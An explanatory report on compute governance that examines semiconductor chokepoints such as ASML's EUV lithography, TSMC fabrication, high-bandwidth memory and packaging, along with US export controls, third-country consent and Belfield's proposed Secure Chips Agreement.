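# Semiconductor supply chokepoints and third-country consent in compute governance

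## What compute governance is and whose consent is in question

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres to influence who develops artificial intelligence and under what rules. "Compute" is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute governance became a practical policy option because a few firms, in the United States and a few friendly states, supply the machines, factories and memory that the best AI chips require. Governments with authority over those firms can stop chips from reaching a country or allow them through on conditions. Researchers and officials disagree about how far this power goes when the receiving countries have not agreed to the rules.

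### Chips, training runs and operations

An AI chip is a data-centre processor for training and running large AI models. The leading designs grew out of graphics processors, which AI researchers took up around 2010 because drawing images and training neural networks both require a huge number of simple multiplications and additions, many of them at once. A neural network is essentially a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. During a training run, the chips pass data (text, in the case of a language model) through the network, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this process many millions of times.

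Running a finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but services with millions of users add up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that inference already made up most AI computing. The best-known developers also use a minority of the world's AI compute. *AI scaling*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, puts the share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30% in 2025. A government that restricts AI chips therefore restricts much more than the training of frontier models, which is one reason countries with no frontier developer still care about the rules.

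The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone who knows the hardware can work it out:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of running time × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of their peak speed. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, the total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers have used such totals to set thresholds in rules. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and one of 10²⁶ in the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule from the last days of the Biden administration that the Trump administration has since rescinded. The run in this example would exceed the European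 threshold but not the American one.

Regulators count the operations used in training because they are easy to count and give some indication of what a model can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) called this the most suitable measure then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It has become less suitable as training methods have changed. Epoch AI notes that pre-training, the long first stage of learning from raw data, took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its act. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages of training, from data generated by other models, and from distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Rules often leave this work out of the count. The problem is more serious for legal thresholds than for chip controls because the newer methods also run on chips,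 although distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from a model trained by one with many.

### Why governments reach for chips

AI developers need compute, data and algorithms, and a government could in principle try to control any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

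Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. The 20,000-chip cluster in the example above would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Large AI data centres cover the area of several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and grid connections. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or doing work unrelated to AI.

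Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Data and algorithms are different because once a paper or a set of model weights is public, it can spread easily and nobody can recall it. But a company can rent a chip on another continent through a cloud provider, so denying that company compute requires controlling the chip's owner as well as where the chip is shipped.

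Chips are quantifiable. An inspector can count them, and their speed, memory and communication bandwidth are measurable. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with talent, which is hard to measure and which liberal states have good reasons not to ration.

The last property is the concentrated supply chain. Several steps in making an AI chip have so few suppliers that whoever controls the step can block everyone downstream. Such a step is called a chokepoint. For example, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Unlike the other three properties, this one may not last. Data centres will need power and space whatever governments do, but the number of firms that can make advanced chips can change, and heavy use of a chokepoint gives those it harms a reason to build a way around it. Sastry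 and colleagues themselves warn that the structure of the supply chain could change.

The present regime dates from 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, develop supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors (*The United States Announces Export Controls*, 2023).

### Suppliers, target and third countries

Compute governance raises a different question of consent for each of three groups of states. Supplier states, chiefly the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, have jurisdiction over the chokepoints. The MIT Center for International Studies stresses that none of them alone produces all the technology that AI needs. The target state, currently China, is the one that a control is mainly meant to restrain. Third countries hold no chokepoint and are not the main target, but the rules affect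 their access to chips or their conduct.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 made third countries central to the debate. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, set it out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. It also restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent out significant amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The bureau says it singled out the five countries because they pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold there may end up serving someone else. The Brazilian Report complains in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) that the rule contains no explanation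 of why Brazil is on the list. Governments that tolerate evasion could face penalties including import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system.

Most of the evidence about how states react to chip controls comes from China, and it can't be applied to Malaysia or Brazil without further argument. China has faced outright refusal, while most third countries have faced paperwork, caps or the threat of them. Unlike most countries, China also has the money, engineers and home market to attempt its own chip industry. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty in AI is unrealistic for most nations, but she does not think they must therefore depend on Washington or Beijing.

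Third countries also differ widely from one another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats a distinction between a "Compute South", which has some computing capacity but little say over how AI develops, and a "Compute Desert", whose members have almost no prospect of using compute to gain influence. A report from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai finds that developing countries differ too much in capability, dependence and regulatory preferences to form an institutionalised third pole any time soon.

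The first reactions to the November rule fit this picture. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, reports that a Thai vice minister called Thailand "prepared" and promised closer scrutiny of data centres, that Singapore said it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to get round other states' laws, and that Indonesia was asking its industry what the rule would cost. Nobody announced a national chip programme. But these statements come from the first days, and a government can easily sound cooperative for that long. A state that cannot make chips can also still resist. It can buy from China if China has chips to sell, ignore traders who re-export American ones, or refuse to admit inspectors.

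### Consent, compliance and legitimacy

Consent here means a state's agreement to the rules. Compliance means following them for any reason, including the lack of an alternative. Legitimacy is the belief, among those bound by the rules, that the rules deserve to be followed. Malaysia's response to the November rule contains some of each.

Two days after the rule became public, a Malaysian minister said the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects so that they would comply once Washington officially communicated its requirements. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government was still asking the US for clarification at that point, so Malaysia was moving to comply before it fully knew what the rule meant.

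Malaysia later gave partial consent. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition under which US companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept any such limit on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had given his reason a week earlier in an interview, which The Straits Times summarised in *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026). If Washington forbids an American company to export to China, Anwar said, that is "fair", because it is a matter between a government and its own company.

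Yet in the same parliamentary session, Anwar said that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. It is hard to say how much of the agreement was consent and how much was compliance. By 6 December, he was sending two ministers to meet chipmakers, with tens of thousands of jobs possibly at stake, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

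All three may well produce the same behaviour this year, but the distinction matters over time. A state that follows a rule only because it has no alternative has strong reason to stop when one appears, and little reason to do more than the minimum until then.

### Denying chips, setting conditions, checking use

How much consent a supplier needs also depends on what it is trying to do. The simplest task is denial, which means refusing to supply chips, memory, chipmaking tools or servicing. A supplier can do this without the target's agreement, but success depends on other suppliers not filling the gap and on third countries, through which chips can leak. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) mentions allegations that China has used Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets.

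Conditional access means supplying chips only to states or firms that accept stated rules. The AI Diffusion Framework, which no one ever enforced, shows how this might work on a large scale. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, a country in the framework's middle tier could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips in 2025–2027 before licence requirements applied. Its government could double that allowance by signing an agreement to align its export controls with American security standards. Under this kind of arrangement, the buyer has to act, if only by signing and reporting, and it can refuse and go without the chips. Firms have less room to refuse than governments. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the main companies in the chip supply chain obey American rules even where no law requires it, because losing the American market would threaten their survival.

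Verification, or checking that a state uses its chips as promised, requires the most cooperation from that state. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry of what chipmakers produce and sell, and supplier states could collect most of those records themselves. It also proposes identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of cloud compute, but someone has to carry these out at the data centres, under the host country's law. The usual model for international inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the agency works with the consent of the states that signed up to it and cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

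Technical measures might reduce the need for consent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes tamper-resistant modules that manufacturers would build into chips, so that the constraints stay with the hardware wherever it goes, even to an adversary. But the paper names adoption, not technical feasibility, as the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware. The modules also wouldn't constrain chips that countries already own.

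### The two positions

On one view, controlling supply is enough, or nearly enough, to govern compute. Countries that cannot make advanced chips must get them from those that can, so the suppliers can set the rules and the buyers will follow them, since going without is worse. The regime needs the suppliers to stay few and act together, while the buyers' agreement is welcome but not required. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives part of this reasoning when it calls the concentration of the chip supply chain "a governance asset" that governments should actively preserve. It would let chipmaking equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification system. Advocates of a proposed Secure Chips Agreement also start from the suppliers' leverage.

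The other view is that imposed rules become less effective over time. States that had no part in making them will look for other suppliers, build their own chips if they can, put little effort into enforcement and resist inspection, each of which weakens the existing suppliers' position. Chatham House holds that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, that people will circumvent any single point of control, and that middle powers have good reason to be wary of relying on AI systems they do not control. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that capping third countries' chips could help to create a rival set of AI technologies led by China. People who take this view tend to want the affected states to help write the rules. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, UN secretary-general António Guterres told a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026 that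 every nation needs a seat at the table.

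## How lithography, chip fabrication and memory limit who can make AI chips

The supply chain for an advanced chip has more than 1,000 steps spread across many countries (Khan, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, 2021). Only a few of these steps are chokepoints, and a supplier's power at each one depends on what a buyer can still do if the supplier refuses to sell.

### Design

Nvidia and most of its rivals design AI chips but own no factories. They use electronic design automation software, which arranges tens of billions of transistors (the tiny switches that do the arithmetic) and checks that the result will work. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is and finds that three firms hold 74% of the market for this software. Designers also need a process design kit, a set of files from the factory that will make the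 chip describing what that factory can print.

A chip designer who loses access to design software can keep using existing copies, without updates or support. Pirating or rewriting software is also easier than building a chipmaking machine. Losing access to a factory is worse because the chip's design is tailored to that factory's process, and engineers must redo much of the work to move it elsewhere. Khan recommended restricting design software only as a backup, in case controls on chipmaking tools failed.

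### EUV lithography

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, one machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto it. Other machines then wash away part of the film, etch the material underneath and add new material. The size of the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

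smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k covers everything else in the process. In practice k is around 0.3, and its physical minimum is 0.25 for dense lines printed in a single exposure. Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print features of about 43 nm. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have an aperture of 0.33, so they can print features of about 12 nm.

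ASML makes 13.5 nm light from molten tin, because no ordinary lamp or laser produces it at the power a factory needs. A generator shoots tin droplets through a chamber at 70 metres per second, and a weak laser pulse flattens each droplet. A stronger pulse then turns the droplet into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light. The machine does this 50,000 times a second. The engineering association IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains that the plasma also emits other wavelengths, so the machine uses mirrors with many thin coatings to select the 13.5 nm light.

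Gases and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a near-vacuum and be steered with mirrors instead of lenses. Even very good mirrors absorb about 30% of the light that hits them, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, the German optics company Zeiss reduced the number of mirrors in one part of the newest EUV machines from four to three. By the same arithmetic, removing one mirror lets through about 40% more light.

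Researchers projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, but ASML did not ship a system for high-volume manufacturing until 2018, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The light source caused much of the delay. Early versions were far too dim for a factory, and debris from the tin plasma that produces the light can ruin the mirrors. Today's machines blow hydrogen and oxygen across the collector, the mirror that gathers this light, to turn stray tin into a gas and carry it away. Even with that experience, ASML needed almost ten more years to develop its latest EUV machines, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55.

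ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and it cannot easily replace some of them. Zeiss is the only supplier of its lenses and mirrors, and Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML says that if Zeiss stopped supplying it, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that hits tin to produce EUV light, according to the trade-fair site World of Photonics. A country that wanted its own EUV machines would have to replace these companies as well as ASML. The chokepoint is therefore partly German as well as Dutch, and ASML also manufactures in the United States.

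ASML (2026) puts its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines. It plans to raise both by 30% in 2027, to roughly 85 and 170, and is looking into another 30% increase for 2028. These increases may not meet demand. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need, and *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (Euronews, 2026) reported the company's warning in October.

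Even a handful of EUV machines could supply a large AI programme, so a ban on them has to stop almost every one. ASML's standard model can expose 230 wafers an hour. If a chip needs 20 EUV exposures and a wafer holds 60 large AI chips, half of which work, one machine running nonstop for a year could do the EUV printing for about 100,000 wafers, or 3 million working chips. The real number would be lower, because machines stop for maintenance and some layers need longer exposures. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, which makes it much harder to smuggle than a chip.

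The machines also need continuing support. The collector mirror typically lasts well over a year before engineers have to swap it for a clean one, according to Bits&Chips. ASML describes maintenance, servicing and upgrades as critical to keeping its machines productive. Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026.

### Immersion DUV and the 7 nm process

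A chipmaker without EUV machines has few alternatives, and the practical one is immersion DUV. China made its 7 nm chips this way, using machines that CSIS says it stockpiled from ASML before export restrictions took effect. Electron-beam machines can draw very fine patterns directly on a wafer, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* explains that they work point by point, which is far too slow for making AI chips in volume.

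"7 nm" is the name of a generation of processes, and no important part of the chip measures 7 nm. The finest wires and the gaps between them are each about 20 nm wide, so the pattern repeats about every 40 nm. An immersion machine, which has a film of water between the lens and the wafer to increase the aperture, cannot print features smaller than about 43 nm in one exposure. Fabs therefore build up a layer's pattern in several stages. A fab can print every other line with one mask (the plate that carries the pattern) and add the remaining lines with a second mask. It can also print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines. The film that remains forms two thin lines in place of each original line, or four if the fab repeats the process.

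These methods reduce throughput, the number of wafers a fab can process in a given time. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, each machine finishes a third as many wafers for that layer. The method that coats the sides of lines uses fewer exposures but adds coating and etching steps. A fab therefore has to add machines or make fewer chips.

They also tend to reduce yield, the share of chips that work. Each extra step is another chance for a defect, and successive patterns must line up to within a few nanometres. A common approximation is:

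yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. If the extra steps double D from 0.1 to 0.2, the yield of a 1-square-centimetre phone chip falls from 90% to 82%. For an AI chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of Nvidia's H100, it falls from 45% to 20%. Actual yields can be much higher than this formula gives, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. But the same defect density reduces the yield of large chips much more, so a country that makes good 7 nm phone chips may still struggle to make AI chips cheaply.

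Low yield makes chips expensive but not impossible to produce. A government that cares more about having chips than about their price can pay for the wasted wafers, provided it has enough immersion machines. Blocking this route requires Japanese as well as Dutch cooperation, because the Japanese company Nikon also sells lithography equipment. A ban on new machines would still leave Chinese fabs with the ones they already have.

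### Fabrication

Even a company with the best lithography machines has to run hundreds of other process steps with very few errors. TSMC, which mostly makes chips that its customers design, does this better than anyone else. According to the research firm TrendForce, TSMC took a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), while Samsung took 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, took 5.4% (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026).

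These shares cover both old and new processes, so they are a poor guide to who can make AI chips. SMIC's share almost matches Samsung's, but much of SMIC's growth that quarter came from parts for consumer electronics and from the simpler chips that surround AI processors. By contrast, 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* that TSMC earned 69% of its third-quarter wafer revenue from 5 nm and more advanced processes. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication, which excludes memory, at 92%.

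A company that TSMC turns away could try Samsung or Intel, which also have EUV machines. But these firms are in South Korea and the United States, so this works only if those governments haven't joined the ban. Even a customer that TSMC accepts may have to wait, because demand for AI processors kept its 5 nm, 4 nm and 3 nm lines full in the second quarter. Chinese designers can use SMIC, which has immersion machines. Most third countries have no advanced fab, so a ban on chipmaking tools would hardly affect them, but they would have to look for another seller if the ban covered finished chips.

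### High-bandwidth memory

A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it. Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second but reads only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory, so it needs to do about 300 operations on each byte to stay busy. Writing an answer with a language model requires far fewer. If the model has 30 billion weights of two bytes each, the chip reads all 60 billion bytes to produce the next token (a word or part of a word) for one user. Reading them takes about 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, so the processor is idle almost all of the time.

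Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so each reading of the weights produces a token for all of them. The number of users they can serve this way is limited because each conversation also takes up memory. Training reuses each weight far more often and depends less on memory speed, but it still needs fast access to large amounts of data. A country with plenty of capable processors can therefore get poor results from them if the memory is too slow.

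High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits millimetres from the processor and exchanges data with it through far more connections than ordinary memory, which sits farther away. To make HBM, the manufacturer grinds memory chips thin, stacks them and connects them with thousands of vertical wires that run through the silicon. This is harder than making ordinary memory because one bad chip or connection can ruin a stack. If each of twelve layers had an independent 98% chance of being good, only about 78% of the stacks would work.

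Three companies shared HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026: SK Hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) (the total is 101% because of rounding). SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest supplier in 2027, according to *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so this change would leave South Korea about as important as before.

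A chipmaker that loses access to all three HBM suppliers can use up its stock, turn to slower types of memory or buy from a new producer. The obvious candidate is CXMT, a Chinese company with 10% of the market for DRAM, the type of memory that is stacked to make HBM. But its DRAM sales don't show that it can make HBM of competitive quality in volume, and Counterpoint doesn't list it as an HBM supplier.

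Buyers in friendly countries also have trouble getting memory. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly five times its level a year earlier, although shipments grew by only about 4%. Most of the large new factories will not start production until 2028. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts that HBM prices will dip in 2026 and rise sharply in 2027.

### Packaging

The last major step joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In ordinary packaging, a chip sits on a board whose wiring is too coarse for the thousands of connections that HBM needs. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin base with much finer wires. A mistake at this stage is expensive because it can ruin a finished processor and several good stacks of memory.

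TSMC does about 90% of this packaging, by Akimitsu's figures. Packaging is still probably easier to copy than EUV lithography or leading-edge fabrication. The wires are around a micrometre wide, which older lithography machines can print, and other chipmakers and packaging companies have similar methods. A buyer cut off from TSMC could use one of those companies, or design a chip with fewer memory stacks and accept lower performance. The main difficulty would be producing enough usable output, which could remain a problem for several years.

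### What a concentration index can and cannot show

Competition authorities measure how few suppliers a market has with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000, which is the maximum. Two equal suppliers give 5,000. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu calculates the index for several layers of the AI supply chain:

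| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that the physical layers are the most concentrated, while public debate focuses on AI developers and cloud companies. The table's packaging score slightly understates concentration because it is TSMC's 90% share squared, with nothing added for the other suppliers. The memory score of 4,174 is out of date. It exactly matches the market shares for the third quarter of 2025 that Lapedus reported in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* (57%, 22% and 21%), but the shares for the second quarter of 2026 give about 3,900.

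For export controls, counting governments may be more useful than counting firms. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean, so grouping the same 2026 shares by home country gives a concentration index of about 7,200. The United States cannot organise an effective memory ban without South Korea's help, and a buyer that loses South Korean supply has only one other country to buy from.

The results also depend on how one defines the market. The market for EUV machines scores 10,000 because only ASML sells them, but a market for all lithography machines would include Nikon and score lower. Akimitsu defends narrow definitions by arguing that chipmakers have no substitute for a step like EUV. That is true for the most advanced chips, but chipmakers can use immersion DUV for 7 nm chips, though it is costly.

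The index also doesn't account for how long it would take to replace a supplier. Packaging scores almost twice as high as memory, but a determined country might well replace TSMC's packaging sooner than it could match SK Hynix's memory. Market share also doesn't measure how many chips, memory stacks or machines a buyer has stockpiled, or whether other suppliers have spare capacity. When ASML and the memory makers have more orders than they can fill, they can refuse one customer and sell to another. In a slump, refusing a customer would cost them revenue and give them more reason to ask their governments for exceptions.

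Akimitsu argues that the danger of a chokepoint is usually losing the input altogether, rather than paying more for it. If a material makes up 1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price raises the chip's cost by only about 0.1%, but without the material nobody can make the chip. The argument is strongest for cheap, specialised materials. Memory is a substantial part of an AI chip's cost, so higher memory prices affect buyers even if nobody cuts off their supply.

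### How soon each kind of denial takes effect

A ban on finished chips works fastest, because it affects a company planning a data centre as soon as the next delivery doesn't arrive. The chips the company already has will keep working for years, so at first the ban only stops it from adding more. If everyone else's computing power doubles each year, a buyer whose stock stays the same will have half its former computing power relative to theirs after one year and a quarter after two. But chips are the easiest of these products to smuggle, and a buyer can rent them abroad.

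A ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly affects only countries that make their own AI chips, and only once their stockpiles run out. HBM is compact and durable, so a chipmaker who expects a ban can buy ahead. If each AI chip uses eight stacks of HBM, a million stacks supply 125,000 chips. Stockpiling is difficult when suppliers are sold out, however, and Lapedus reported that they had been for some time.

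Refusing to sell chipmaking tools takes the longest to have an effect. A fab with working machines can keep producing, so the ban mainly prevents it from expanding or moving to finer processes. Advance warning also gives buyers time to stockpile, as China did with immersion DUV machines. The machines can last for decades. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography system in the early 1990s, and nearly all of those machines are still in use. But the ban's effects last, because a country that needs EUV machines may have to repeat decades of work to develop its own.

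A supplier can affect machines it sold years ago by withholding spare parts and servicing. ASML says that American rules already limit the support that US persons can give to advanced fabs in China. An EUV machine cut off from all support would need a new collector mirror within a few years at most, and other parts might fail first. But China's commercial fabs have no EUV machines, because export controls stopped ASML from shipping them. Their immersion machines are easier to keep running. A fab can store parts, take them from other machines or train its own engineers, though output will probably suffer. Maintaining old machines is hard even with the original manufacturer's help. ASML has had to redesign electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer old components to keep its PAS 5500 machines running until at least 2035.

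Some consumables could run out sooner than spare parts. Photoresist generally keeps for only months, so a fab cannot stockpile it for long. Khan wanted the United States and its allies to control advanced photoresists and photomasks, among other products.

In 2021, Khan proposed using slow and fast controls together. The allies would deny China advanced lithography tools while continuing to sell it chips for most peaceful, commercial purposes. China would remain dependent on imported chips, so the suppliers could withhold them from military or other dangerous users. Most third countries have no advanced fabs, so they already depend on imported chips without any ban on tools. Suppliers can put pressure on them through finished chips and rented computing power.

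## The case that suppliers can enforce rules without the buyers' agreement

The argument that suppliers can enforce rules on AI whether or not the buyers agree has four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs a very large number of advanced chips.
2. A few firms, in a few friendly states, control the steps needed to make those chips.
3. The governments of those states can act together.
4. Chips date quickly, so a buyer that loses access falls further behind each year.

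If these hold, a state will follow the rules as long as

value of access − cost of the rules > value of the best alternative

A state that rejects the suppliers' rules might have to rely on old chips, domestically made ones, or chips that it smuggles in or rents abroad. In the strong version of the argument, these alternatives are so poor that states will follow any rule the suppliers are likely to write, which makes their consent unnecessary. In a weaker version, suppliers only have a lot of bargaining power, which they can use to bring reluctant states into an agreement.

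Three detailed proposals for using chips this way, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, are all closer to the weaker version. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, comes nearest to the strong version in one sentence of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield argues that once a non-proliferation regime for chips exists, states will have an incentive to join "whether they initially agreed with it or not", because they want to keep their access. But that incentive may be too weak to make a state join, and Belfield expects the main members to join mostly because they are worried about frontier AI themselves.

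The four premises show that suppliers can withhold future chips, but not that they can control how a country uses the chips it already has. To enforce a rule about use, suppliers must also be able to detect a breach, and the country must care about losing the next generation of chips. The argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly chips become outdated.

### How well the premises hold

Training a frontier model takes a large number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Completing that run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, and few countries have close to that many in one place.

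American companies also own most of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The United States therefore has authority over both the main owners of AI chips and the companies that design them.

On the second premise, Belfield adds an economic argument to the evidence on market shares. Several of the near-monopolies in the supply chain earn high profit margins, which normally attract competitors. Competitors have tried and failed, so the barriers to entry must be very high. This is good evidence about commercial rivals but weaker evidence about a government that has lost access, because such a government may be willing to fund a domestic supplier that never makes a profit.

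Belfield says the supplier states cooperate on current export controls because they share a concern about China's capabilities and are allied with the United States. Neither reason obviously applies to refusing chips to Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, and the suppliers have disagreed even about China.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal copies part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Its Article III restricts members' exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. In Belfield's version, a new International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether countries follow them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would then refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country that did not comply.

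To qualify, a country would sign a verifiable commitment, keep track of its AI chips and regulate its own developers in line with the agency's safeguards. Its developers might have to notify the government before a frontier training run, protect their model weights from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. The country could then buy as many chips as it could afford. If it broke the rules, the members would stop selling to it and could resume once it complied.

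Belfield would leave small purchases and ordinary chips alone. He and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

He describes four stages:

- Chipmakers and sellers give each advanced chip a unique identity and report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
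- Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample. If a chip goes missing, its last recorded holder is to blame.
- Manufacturers build controls into new chips. These could verify a chip's location, limit how many chips can work together, or make a chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate.
- The members refuse large numbers of chips to states that have not joined the AI agency's system.

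Of the first three stages, only the audits depend much on the host country's permission. Certificates would address much of the gap in the basic argument by letting a supplier disable chips it had already sold. But a buyer might see that ability as a threat to its security and pay more for a chip without it.

Only the supplier states, and arguably Germany because of Zeiss, have to take an active part. Belfield shows how favourable this is by comparing it with nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, controls a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear-weapons uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

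The comparison shows that fewer parties have to agree, but it also means that each one matters more. If one of 59 manufacturers ignores an embargo, the buyer gains one source, which may be small or poor. If the Netherlands dropped its controls on EUV machines, the embargo on those machines would end. Nuclear suppliers also had broad consent. Nearly every state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and those without nuclear weapons accepted inspections, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Even with that consent, the system took time to develop. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and Belfield notes that states agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s.

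Belfield thinks other countries would join for one of two reasons. Governments that regulate their own AI developers won't want a "compute haven" elsewhere, like a tax haven, to undercut them and perhaps produce dangerous systems. Countries without that worry would join to get chips. He also argues that chips are hard to stockpile, because a new generation makes the old one uncompetitive within a few years or even months.

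### Belfield's objections to his own scheme

Belfield discusses three drawbacks. The most practical is that a ban encourages people to get round it by smuggling chips, doing more with less compute, or building a domestic supply chain. He replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, that most assessments found little smuggling, and that a full domestic supply chain was years if not decades away.

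That reply was convincing for China in 2024, but less so for countries that could still buy chips fairly freely, because the Agreement would have given them a new reason to seek chips elsewhere. The American rule of November 2026 has since imposed licence requirements on five of those countries, so an agreement would now have a smaller additional effect there.

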